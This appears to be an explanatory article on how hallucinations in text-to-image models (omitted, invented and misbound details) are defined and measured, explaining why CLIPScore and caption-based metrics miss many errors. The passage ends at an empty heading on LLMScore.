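# Measuring Visual Hallucination in Text-to-Image Models: Omitted Details, Invented Details and What the Metrics Miss

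## What counts as a hallucination in a generated image?

Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image, generate images from a written description called a prompt. An image can look flawless and still depart from its prompt by omitting an object, applying a colour to the wrong object or including something nobody requested. Researchers call such errors hallucinations but disagree about which errors the word covers, so the same image can count as a failure in one paper and a success in another.

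### From prompt to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that adds a little noise to a training image at each of many steps, until only noise is left, and a reverse process that generates new images. In the reverse process, a neural network learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and subtracting its predictions step by step turns pure noise into a new image.

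A second neural network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that represents a text or an image. The denoising network receives the prompt's embeddings as input at every step. In the early Stable Diffusion models, the encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Newer generators tend to use a large language model instead. *SeFi-Image* (2026), a report on one of these generators, justifies the choice by the language model's ability to handle counting, spatial reasoning and relationships between several objects. The denoising usually runs on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. In the model that the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes, the compressed version is 16 times smaller in height and width,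 and generation takes 40 denoising steps, or 4 in a faster variant.

Embeddings also underlie some of the most popular scores for generated images. Networks such as CLIP give related inputs embeddings that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out their magnitudes. The result lies between −1 and 1. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1 because they point the same way, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0. The whole picture and the whole sentence get a single score, however many numbers the lists contain.

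The starting noise comes from a random seed, so the same prompt gives a different picture for every seed, and some of those pictures are right where others are wrong. Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, tested two early Stable Diffusion models on prompts that named four objects. A single image showed all four only 27% of the time for version 1.4 and 31% for version 2. Yet for 80% of the prompts, at least one of eleven seeds gave a complete image. Luck explains a good deal of that, though not all: if every prompt were equally hard, eleven independent tries at 27% would succeed at least once for about 97% of prompts, so some prompts must be hard whatever the seed. (Both models are several generations old, and the rates are out of date.)

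Many systems now also rewrite the prompt before generating an image. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a "prompt enhancer", a language model that expands a short request with details of lighting, material and layout. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons about a basic prompt, and can search the web, before it produces the final image. Rewriting makes it harder to say which part of the system is at fault for an invented detail. If the rewriter adds a vase to the description and the generator draws it, the generator has followed its instructions, but the image still contains a vase the user didn't ask for.

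Autoregressive generators instead predict a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, often from coarse to fine. OpenAI has declined to specify which approach Images 2.0 uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). The approach makes no difference when judging whether a finished picture matches its prompt.

### One prompt, ten atoms

Take the prompt "A grey cat wearing a red collar sits on a blue chair, and a key lies under the chair". Checking a picture against it is easier after breaking the sentence into atoms, the smallest requirements that a person or a program can check alone. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, a benchmark for image generators, treat each object, attribute and relation as an atom. In their counting "three pink pigs" has three atoms and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five, while "a" and "and"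 add nothing. The cat prompt then has ten:

- four objects: cat, collar, chair, key
- three colours: the cat is grey, the collar is red, the chair is blue
- three relations: the cat wears the collar, the cat sits on the chair, the key lies under the chair

Now suppose the model returns a sharp, well-lit picture of a grey cat in a red collar on a blue chair. There is no key, and a vase stands on the floor. The missing key is an omission, something the prompt asks for that the image does not show. It makes two atoms wrong, the key's presence and its position. The image therefore has 8 of 10 atoms right, an atom-level accuracy of 80%. Kamath and colleagues accept an image at the prompt level only if every atom is correct, so this one fails.

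The vase is an invention, something the image shows that the prompt neither specifies nor implies. None of the ten atoms is about the vase, so the image would still have scored ten out of ten if it had included the key.

A misbinding is a requested attribute attached to the wrong object. If the prompt asks for a red collar and a blue chair and the model swaps the colors, every word of the prompt still matches something in the picture, but two atoms, the color of the collar and the color of the chair, are wrong.

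Whether a detail counts as an invention depends on whether the prompt implies it, which can be hard to judge. A cat implies whiskers, and a chair under some kind of roof probably implies a floor, but it is less clear whether that chair implies a rug or a window. Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. When they asked models for a table, the models tended to add chairs and cutlery, and human raters did not reach a consensus on which additions were unnecessary.

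### One word, four meanings

In psychology, a hallucination is an experience as vivid as perception but without an outside stimulus. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) traces the term's use in computer vision back to super-resolution, the sharpening of coarse images, where the purpose was to hallucinate plausible detail. The term came to mean an error in tasks such as image captioning, where a system might describe an object that is not in the photograph. Researchers now use it in at least four ways for image generators.

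Many definitions treat a hallucination as a failure to meet the prompt's requirements. *InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any content that "contradicts or omits" something the prompt states explicitly: a wrong attribute, a missing object or part, a wrong layout, or an action that does not take place. Betti and colleagues limit it to requested objects that fail to appear. Qin and colleagues include every inconsistency between image and prompt, so their "object hallucination" covers both missing objects and objects the prompt didn't mention. The *InfiHall-Bench* definition is practical because the prompt supplies the checklist, but it excludes additions that contradict nothing in the prompt, such as an unrequested vase.

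In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) would count the vase as a hallucination but not the missing key. They define hallucination as what a model adds beyond the prompt because of its own learned biases, and they call a failure to deliver what the prompt requested misalignment. They argue that checking alignment sets only a lower bound, the least an image has to contain, while checking for hallucination sets an upper bound on what the model may add on its own. Their taxonomy has three parts.

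- Object hallucination is the appearance of entities that the prompt does not mention, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples" or a rider on "a horse". Formally, if the prompt specifies a set of objects O, and the image contains a non-empty set O′ that shares no member with O, then O′ is hallucinated.
- Attribute hallucination is a property that the prompt neither states nor implies: "a doctor" who is consistently a man in a white coat, or "a wedding cake" that is always white and tiered.
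- Relation hallucination is an interaction between two objects that the prompt does not entail. "A man and a dog" becomes a man walking the dog on a leash.

In the cat picture, the vase is an object hallucination. If the key came out as ornate brass for every seed, that would be an attribute hallucination, and if the cat always stared down at the key, that would be a relation hallucination.

The distinction is useful, but the definitions still need work. Read literally, the formula for objects counts the floor under the chair as a hallucination, because it doesn't exempt what the prompt implies, as the other two formulas do. Attributes are harder to define because any single image has to settle details that the prompt left open. A prompt can mention a doctor without specifying the doctor's sex, but a picture usually has to show it. As the words "consistently" and "always" in the examples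 suggest, the bias shows only across many images of the same prompt, whereas an invented vase can be found in a single image. Kasaei and Rohban themselves describe the relation cases as "not errors per se". Their short position paper reports no measurements and leaves it to others to separate harmless scene-filling from distortion. Some developers do draw a similar distinction, though. The Qwen-Image-2.0 report lists "concept omission" and "hallucinated content" as separate faults.

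Aithal and colleagues leave the prompt out altogether. For them a hallucination is a sample that could never occur in the training data, and the familiar case is a hand with an extra or missing finger. If q(x) is the probability of an image x under the real data distribution, the set of hallucinations is

H = {x : q(x) < ε},

with ε equal to zero or vanishingly small. This usage is still alive: *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) opens with "implausible samples" and the same example of fingers. Nobody knows q for the billions of images behind a commercial generator, so the definition works best in experiments with artificial data. It also has an odd consequence for ordinary prompts. One of the requests in GenEval 2 is for a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. If nothing like that exists in the data, then a perfectly obedient picture of it falls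 inside H.

The remaining meaning of hallucination concerns facts about the world. *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2024) calls an image hallucinated when it fails to depict factual content, even if it matches the wording of the prompt. For example, a drawing of a molecule can have the wrong number of hydrogen atoms even though the prompt gave no number. The paper's test, I-HallA, uses prompts from science and history textbooks, so the images can be checked against known facts. Chen and colleagues count both kinds of error as hallucinations, calling factual errors "factuality" hallucination and mismatches with the prompt "faithfulness" hallucination.

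A few versions of the cat picture show how much the choice matters. The table assumes the training data contains many ordinary cats, chairs and vases, and no five-legged cats.

| Image | Contradicts or omits a requirement (Qiao and colleagues) | Adds content beyond the prompt (Kasaei and Rohban) | Could not occur in the training data (Aithal and colleagues) | Wrong about the world (Lim and colleagues) |
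| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key missing, nothing added | yes | no | no | no |
| All ten atoms right, vase added | no | yes | no | no |
| Collar blue, chair red | yes | no | no | no |
| All ten atoms right, cat has five legs | no | arguable | yes | yes |

The measured rate also depends on the definition in real data. *VIGIL* (Wojciechowicz, Łubniewska and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task, in which a model places one or two products from reference photographs into a new scene. Annotators labelled 1,269 images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with five kinds of hallucination, from changes in a product's appearance to bad shadows. By that broad standard, 81% of the images contained a hallucination. Under Betti and colleagues' definition, the rate for the same images would be about 5%, because the annotators recorded only 69 object omissions. The scheme groups unwanted extra objects with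 misplaced ones, so there is no separate figure for inventions.

### Omission as recall, invention as precision

Information retrieval, the study of search, has two standard measures for errors like these. Recall is the share of wanted items that appear, so omission lowers it. Precision is the share of items appearing that were wanted, so invention lowers it. The picture with the vase and no key has a recall of 8/10. If the vase counts as one extra atom, eight of the picture's nine atoms were requested, so precision is 8/9, or 0.89. A picture of only a grey cat would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.2. Misbinding lowers both measures. If the colours of the collar and chair are swapped, two unrequested atoms replace two requested ones, and recall and precision are both 0.8.

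*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), a benchmark built from 1,300 illustrations in natural-science papers, scores generators along these lines. Its "instruction faithfulness" is a form of recall that averages scores over the atoms the prompt requires, with half credit for partial matches such as the right object in the wrong place. Its "semantic precision" is 1 − U/(S + U), where S and U are the numbers of supported and unsupported atoms in the generated figure. Details that are missing from the prompt but appear in the published illustration count as supported, and are also scored separately as useful enrichment. Different models led on the two main measures. Of the nine models tested, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the highest faithfulness, 0.664 against 0.515 for Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro, but Qwen had the highest precision, 0.747 against 0.703.

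Precision is the less reliable of the two measures. The prompt fixes the ten wanted atoms in advance, but no rule sets how many atoms to count for an unrequested vase. A judge who also notes that the vase is white, that it holds a tulip and that it stands beside the chair has found five unrequested atoms (vase, white, tulip, holding, beside), and precision falls from 0.89 to 0.62 for the same image. There is also no published original to consult about which extras are acceptable around a cat on a chair.

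From here on, "hallucination" means an omission, an invention or a misbinding relative to the user's original prompt, not any rewritten version. The narrower term "counting hallucination" refers to an image with a number of objects or parts that never occurs in the training data, and "factual error" refers to a mistake about the world.

A borderline case remains when a prompt mentions something without requesting it and the model draws it anyway. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this over-realization in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*. If the cat prompt had ended with "and there is no dog", the model might well have drawn a dog. Given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", one generator put a tiger on the team's emblem. Huang and colleagues point out that existing tests check that mentioned things appear and unmentioned things don't, and neither check fits these cases. The dog and the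 tiger are both inventions in the sense used here because the prompts don't ask for them, although Huang and colleagues class cases like the tiger, where the picture is still coherent, as a warning rather than an error.

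## Why can an image lose a requested detail and keep a high CLIP score?

CLIPScore, a common automatic check of a picture against its prompt, compares one CLIP embedding of the whole image with one CLIP embedding of the whole text. If the prompt asks for a cat with a key, a picture of the cat without the key can score almost as high as one that matches the prompt fully. This is partly because CLIP was trained to match images with captions, a task that small details seldom affect. It is also because a single score covers every detail in the prompt, so when there are ten, missing one changes the score little.

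### Learning to tell pairs apart

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because many different texts can accompany one picture. They then switched to the easier task of matching each complete text to its image, which made training about four times more efficient.

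The method is called contrastive training. Each step takes a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder embed all of them, and the program computes the cosine between each image and each text. Training then pushes up the N cosines of the true pairs and pushes down the other N² − N. If s_ij is the cosine between image i and text j, the probability that the model gives to the right text for image i is

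p_i = exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ),

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the model separates close cosines. The loss is the average of −log p_i over the images, averaged again with the same quantity for each text across all the images.

This task may rarely require noticing a key under a chair. Radford and colleagues collected their pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. A random batch therefore holds, on average, fewer than two pairs collected for any one query, such as "cat", and nearly all the rival texts are about something else. Training also capped 1/τ at 100. At that setting, a true text whose cosine is 0.15 above every one of its 32,767 rivals receives 99% of the probability. If the cat and the chair are enough to produce that lead, encoding the key can add at most the remaining 1%.

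Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how much fine structure a model needs to match images with captions. They took two standard collections of captioned photographs, shuffled the words in the captions, and measured how well CLIP and similar models could still find the matching image or text. They also cut the photographs into strips or nine squares and shuffled the pieces. Most models lost only a little accuracy. A model can therefore match images with captions well without encoding which object is under which, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that contrastive training does little to make it learn more.

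### A score made for captions

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to grade machine-written captions without paying people to write reference captions for comparison. Their formula is

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0),

where c is the embedding of the caption and v that of the image. They never saw a negative cosine, and most values lay between 0 and about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches the scores over roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.28 gives a CLIPScore of 0.70. (Many papers on image generation report 100 times the cosine instead, and the same pair would then score 28.) In a set of captions that experts had graded from 1 to 4, the score's rank correlation with the grades was 0.512, slightly better than the best earlier metric, which did use references, at 0.501.

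Researchers then applied the same formula to generated images. Instead of comparing captions for one photograph, they used it to compare images for one prompt, and those images are often near-copies of one another. CLIP also works at low resolution. The version that Hessel and colleagues use as standard shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a 7-by-7 grid of squares. A key 60 pixels long in a 1,024-pixel picture shrinks to 13 pixels, less than half the width of one square.

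### What a key is worth

A toy calculation shows how little one missing object may cost. It is an illustration and not a model of how CLIP works. Suppose the embedding of the cat prompt is the sum of seven components, one for each of the words grey, cat, red, collar, blue, chair and key. Suppose also that the components are at right angles to one another and equally long, and that a picture's embedding is the sum of the components for what it shows. A perfect picture then has a cosine of 1 with the prompt. Without the key, the picture keeps six of the seven components, and the cosine is

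6 / (√7 × √6) = √(6/7) ≈ 0.926,

a fall of 7%.

Equal weights overstate the key's contribution, though. If its component is a fifth as long as the others, the cosine without it is √(6/6.04), a fall of 0.3%. An invented vase adds an eighth component, which lengthens the picture's embedding without bringing it closer to the prompt. Swapping the collar's red with the chair's blue leaves the same seven components in the sum, so the cosine does not change.

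| Picture | Change in cosine, equal weights | Change in cosine, key and vase at one fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key missing | −7.4% | −0.3% |
| Key present, vase added | −6.5% | −0.3% |
| Key missing, vase added | −14.3% | −0.7% |
| Red and blue swapped | 0 | 0 |

Real cosines are nearer 0.3 than 1 because an image embedding also carries a lot of content that isn't in the prompt. In the toy calculation, adding a lot of this unrelated content increases the drop in score from a missing key, but at most roughly doubles it. The drop becomes 14% with equal weights and 0.7% when the key has one fifth the weight of each other detail. The extra content also shrinks the drop caused by the vase.

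For a picture that would have scored 28 on the 100-point scale, losing the key therefore lowers the score by about 2 to 4 points in the generous case and 0.1 to 0.2 in the other, depending on how much unrelated content the picture holds. Changing the random seed can easily change the score by as much. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image generators, reports CLIP scores for 80 prompts per concept at nine seeds. The unmodified generator's average scores were between about 22 and 28, with standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.62 points across seeds. Each average covers 80 images, so if the images vary independently, a single image's score would vary about nine times as much, by 2 to 5.5 points. Some of that variation must be real, since some seeds produce worse matches than others, but a score a few points lower on one picture doesn't show that the key is missing.

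Averaging over large sets of images reduces the noise. In *Shiva-DiT* (2026), which tests a way of speeding up generators, the average CLIP score varied by only 0.03 to 0.07 points across five seeds. So a developer could in principle detect a model that always drops the key, even if each omission lowered the score by only 0.1 points. If the model dropped it in one picture out of five, the average would fall by 0.02 points, which is less than the variation between seeds.

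A model can also get better at following prompts without changing its average CLIP score. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) tested a sampling method for autoregressive generators on three models, with ten seeds each. For LlamaGen, the method raised the score on DPG, a test that asks questions about images made from long prompts, from 43.74 to 48.87, while the CLIP score stayed at 25.95. For STAR, DPG hardly moved (70.28 to 70.40), while the CLIP score rose from 25.47 to 25.63. DPG uses its own prompts, so the two scores come from different images, but a developer who tracked only the CLIP score would have missed LlamaGen's larger improvement.

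Some measurements support the idea that the objects in a picture share a limited budget. In the toy calculation, a picture of k equal objects has a cosine of 1/√k with the label of any one of them, so each label fits less well as objects are added. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that pattern for photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The more objects a photograph contains, the further its embedding lies from each object's label. Beyond six to eight objects, the photograph is about as close to the labels as images of random noise are.

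*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) treats CLIPScore as the information that image and text share, divided by the square root of all the information in the image. As generators improve, their pictures gain texture, lighting and background faster than they gain matches with the prompt, so the score can fall even as people like the pictures more. CLIPScore therefore penalizes unrequested content, but it can't distinguish an invented vase from ordinary detail such as a well-painted floor.

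How far a word moves an embedding is a poor guide to the word's importance. *TIE* (2026) masked words inside the CLIP text encoders that feed an image generator. Masking function words (such as "a" and "the") moved the embeddings 8.4 times as far as masking the attribute under test. But masking function words made the generator lose the target concept only 1.5 percentage points more often, compared with 58.5 points for masking the attribute. *TIE* tested the embeddings a generator receives rather than CLIPScore, but both depend on the same kind of encoder.

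### Word order, binding and number

The swapped colours in the table don't lower the score because the toy sum doesn't depend on which colour belongs to which object. Real CLIP models come surprisingly close to that. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration with a set of 400 examples. Each example has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both photographs, the image score if it picks the right photograph for both captions, and the group score if it does both.

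| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random choice | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

Only the image score resembles grading a generator, and CLIP did worse than chance on it. A model that scores the same photograph higher for both captions always gets one of the two choices wrong, which can put it below chance. When both photographs came from the same series, with similar people and backgrounds, CLIP's image score was zero. Two outputs from the same generator for the same prompt can be just as similar.

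Winoground is small, and some of its examples also require common sense or knowledge of idioms. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a larger and simpler test, ARO, from photographs whose objects, attributes and relations people had already labelled. For a picture of a crouched cat and an open door, for example, a model has to choose between the correct caption and one with the two adjectives swapped. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time on attributes and 56% on spatial relations, compared with 50% for guessing.

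Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, showed that CLIP's embeddings record which attribute goes with which object, although for some years the natural reading was that they don't. Using computer-generated scenes of two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube, they trained a linear classifier to identify the colour (or other attribute) of a given object from the embedding alone. No combination of object and attribute appeared in both the training and the test scenes, so the classifier could not succeed by memory. It was right 95% to 99% of the time on image embeddings and at least 99% on text embeddings, against 12% or 25% for guessing. But when the researchers used the cosine similarity between image and text embeddings to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, accuracy was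 between 50% and 58%.

The image and text embeddings both encode that the cube is red, but in different directions. Cosine similarity measures only how well the two embeddings align, so this information does not contribute to the score. Koishigarina and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying the text embeddings by a single learned matrix, without changing either encoder. Accuracy on the swapped captions rose to between 94% and 97%.

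The gain was much smaller on real photographs. Accuracy on ARO's attributes rose from 63% to 69%, although relations improved from 63% to 82%. The classifiers' accuracy on image embeddings also fell in crowded images, from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many, so the image encoder does lose some of the information. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) describes a similar pattern for text. A separate embedding for "large red rubber sphere" finds that object almost perfectly in synthetic scenes, but merging the embeddings of several objects into one vector destroys the structure that made them useful.

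CLIP handles number no better than binding. In *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave nine CLIP models pictures of different numbers of randomly placed circles. The embeddings were so similar that the pictures were hard to tell apart by quantity. Among 25 number words, "zero" was the closest both to "fewer" and to "more". Circles on a plain background are a narrow test, and the two largest models separated the pictures somewhat better than the rest. Zhang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the encoders learn to ignore number because few web captions give a count and training pulls "circles" towards every picture of circles, however many it contains.

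### A small object, low in the frame and last in the prompt

The one-fifth weight in the toy calculation was an assumption. Recent studies give several reasons to expect a key under a chair to carry less weight than the cat, but none measures the ratio.

One reason is that CLIP tends to recognise the most prominent object in an image and treat the rest as context. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well CLIP could identify all the objects in COCO photographs from a list of 80 categories. Its mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the categories that are present above those that are absent, was 36.9%, compared with 78.5% for a conventional network trained on the labels. Because that training gave the conventional network an advantage, the team also estimated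 the score CLIP should reach, given how often its top prediction is correct. The estimate was 65.8%, still far above CLIP's actual score.

An object's position in the frame also matters. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 CLIP-family models on photographs of a small object on, under or beside a table or chair. Each model had to match the photograph to one of four descriptions: the small object, the furniture, both, or a distractor. The correct answer was always "both". The smaller of two OpenAI models chose it for 62.9% of the pictures with the object on the furniture, near the centre of the frame, and for 31.9% of those with it underneath or beside the furniture. The larger model's figures were 94.2% and 76.7%. The smaller version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, fell from 65.7% to 10.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

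All 17 models showed a gap. Because an object under a chair may also be smaller or partly hidden, Chew and colleagues repeated the test with fixed-size objects pasted into the centre or outer ring of a grid, and the gap remained. They traced the gap to pooling, which condenses the encoder's information about all the squares of the image into one embedding. The parts of the network that handle individual squares still responded to the object at the edge, but the final embedding no longer contained information about it.

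By contrast, Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, moved one strip of a photograph to different positions, blanked out the rest, and found that matching was usually best with the strip at the beginning or end, not in the middle. The two experiments test different things. Chew and colleagues' photographs contain a central object that competes for attention, as a generated scene does, so their study is probably the better guide to the missing key.

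There is less disagreement about the text side, where early words count for more. Wu and Albreiki split long captions into six segments and gave the text encoder one segment at a time, in each of the six positions. Matching was best when the segment came first, regardless of its original position. When they moved the first segment to the end, accuracy for Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts, fell from 58% to 28%. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, got a similar effect by putting the uninformative sentence "This is a photo." before a caption. Matching got worse in all four models they tried, most of all in Google's newer SigLIP and SigLIP2, where even a single added sentence caused a large drop.

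The cat prompt mentions the key near the end, but at about twenty words it fits into CLIP's text encoder, which accepts at most 77 tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), or three to four sentences. SigLIP's limit is 64 tokens. The detailed captions in the four collections that Lavoie and colleagues examined average between 131 and 174 tokens. If a program cuts such a caption at the limit, a detail named after the cut has no effect on the score. This is a problem now that many systems expand short prompts into long descriptions before generating an image.

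### When generated pictures outscore photographs

If CLIPScore measured agreement with the text, real photographs should score higher than generated images on captions that people wrote for those photographs. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*. They used four models of the time to generate images for 1,000 COCO captions, one per model for each caption. They then collected three human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how well each generated image and each original photograph matched its caption.

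| Source of the image | Human rating of the match | CLIPScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real photograph | 4.78 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| LAFITE | 3.73 | 0.82 |
| CogView2 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| GLIDE | 2.96 | 0.68 |

Two generators had higher CLIPScores than the photographs, even though people rated the photographs best. LAFITE had the highest CLIPScore, but raters judged its images a full point worse than the photographs at matching the captions and gave them only 1.77 out of 5 for realism. CogView2 and GLIDE had the same CLIPScore, but their human ratings differed by more than half a point.

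LAFITE's result is probably due to its training loss, which rewards agreement between CLIP embeddings and is therefore very close to the metric itself. A generator trained this way can raise the CLIP cosine with any visual feature that the image encoder associates with the words, even if a person would not recognise the object. Otani and colleagues see this as a typical case of a measure losing its value once developers optimise for it.

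That doesn't explain Stable Diffusion's scores, since it wasn't trained to raise them. Otani and colleagues suggest that even real photographs and their captions lie some distance apart in CLIP's space, and that Stable Diffusion's images already fall within that distance. If so, the score has saturated, and further gains are little evidence of a better match. Another possible reason follows from the argument about rich pictures. A photograph of a kitchen contains many things its caption leaves out, while a generator working only from the caption may draw a plainer kitchen with the named objects in the middle.

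Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP as its text encoder. *DOS* (2025) describes how the generator in SDXL, a later model in the family, receives the embeddings at all 77 text positions and one pooled embedding of the whole prompt. A generator with this design can share a weakness with CLIPScore. If the encoder doesn't clearly represent which object should be red, the generator may colour the wrong one, and the score won't reflect the mistake. In a counting example from Zhang and colleagues, a CLIP-based Stable Diffusion model asked for five pandas mostly drew seven.

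Newer generators that process their prompts with a large language model avoid this overlap. But their CLIP scores rise little when they make the right object red, because the metric still can't distinguish which object is red.

### The case for keeping it

CLIPScore is still useful. It takes very little compute, and in 2021 Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card. It needs no reference images and no judge model to write or answer questions. It also does well in T2IScoreScore, a later test of metrics for generated images.

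CLIPScore is often lower when a caption gets a detail wrong. Hessel and colleagues tested it on 32,000 photographs, each with a correct caption and one in which a single noun had been changed, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle". The correct caption scored higher 87.2% of the time.

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, used CLIPScore to rank 5,000 photographs by how well they matched a description, then checked where the photograph it described placed. Descriptions that combined details from five people's captions put the right photograph at rank 12 on average, against 27 for a single caption. Wordier versions of the single caption, with no added facts, did slightly worse than the original. The researchers also had a language model change one detail in each of 37 detailed captions, three times over. The average rank of the right photograph worsened from 17.05 to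 30.91.

Extra facts and wrong facts both move the score in the right direction, but it is less clear how much that helps with the missing key. Both experiments change the text and keep the photograph, and CLIP did better on Winoground when the text changed than when the image did. The changed detail was often a named object, and neither experiment swapped attributes between objects. A rank of 31 out of 5,000 still puts the wrong description in the top 1%, so a user who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect an error. Kapur and colleagues warn that their measure does not replace hallucination detection.

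Better encoders fix some of the weaknesses. Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained CLIP with near-miss examples, including captions with their words rearranged, to produce NegCLIP. In Koishigarina and colleagues' comparison, NegCLIP raised accuracy from 63% to 81% on ARO's relations and from 63% to 71% on its attributes. Lavoie and colleagues reduced the preference for early words by removing the opening summary sentence from training captions and putting empty tokens before the remaining text.

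But fixing one weakness in an encoder doesn't fix the others. In Chew and colleagues' test, NegCLIP recognised both objects in only 22.6% of the off-centre pictures, fewer than the original CLIP of the same size. SigLIP scored 97.1% on central objects but 69.6% on objects away from the centre, and was among the models most sensitive to word position. Changing the encoder also means that new scores can't be compared with those published for the old one.

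CLIPScore is therefore most useful for coarse checks, such as discarding images unrelated to their prompts. For finer checks, researchers increasingly use larger vision-language models, which process the image and the text together. VQAScore, for example, uses the probability that such a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. *Setting the Stage* (2025) compared a CLIP score with ratings by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts that specify where objects should be. Gemini's choices agreed better with people's on the fine details.

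## Does it help to caption the image and compare the caption with the prompt?

Captioning a generated image turns the check into a comparison between two texts, the caption and the prompt, which a large language model can do fairly well. The caption is the weak step because captioning models leave out a lot of what is visible, so a caption that doesn't mention a key is poor evidence that the picture has no key.

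Hartwig, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation*, write the general recipe as

score(t, x) = D(t, η(x)),

where t is the prompt, x the image, η a captioning model, and D any measure of how well two texts agree.

### Counting words or matching facts

The older choices for D come from research on translation, summarization and captioning. BLEU calculates four shares: how many of the caption's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in a reference text, here the prompt. The score is the geometric mean of these shares, reduced if the caption is shorter than the reference. CIDEr gives more weight to word sequences that are rare across a collection of captions. *From Show to Tell* (2021) explains that ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between.

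SPICE compares the content of texts rather than their wording. A parser turns each text into a scene graph, a list of objects, attributes and relations such as (cat), (cat, grey) and (cat, on, chair). The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the matching entries. The list for the cat prompt consists of the ten atoms.

Suppose a captioner describes three pictures without mistakes. The example scores below ignore punctuation and assume a perfect SPICE parser that accepts synonyms.

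| Picture | Caption | BLEU | SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colours of collar and chair swapped | A grey cat wearing a blue collar sits on a red chair, and a key lies under the chair | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Key missing | A grey cat wearing a red collar sits on a blue chair | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| All ten atoms right | There is a key beneath a blue chair, where a gray cat with a red collar is sitting | 0 | 1.00 |

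BLEU scores the only correct picture zero because its caption shares no four-word sequence with the prompt. SPICE ranks the pictures correctly, but its advantage is smaller in practice. The paper that introduced it, *SPICE* (2016), measured how well metrics matched people's grades for captions of photographs. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.45 for SPICE, 0.42 for METEOR, a word-matching metric that accepts synonyms, and 0.14 for BLEU. The correlation between different people's grades was 0.73.

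The scores were weaker still on generated images. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the captioning model BLIP-2 to describe 800 images from five early generators and compared the captions with the prompts. Kendall's τ with people's ratings was 0.27 for METEOR, 0.23 for SPICE and 0.19 for BLEU. CLIPScore, which needs no caption, also reached 0.23. Hu and colleagues partly blamed the captioner, which might describe a picture as "a field of grass with trees in the background" and leave out its main content. Caption-based metrics also rank low in T2IScoreScore.

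### LLMScore

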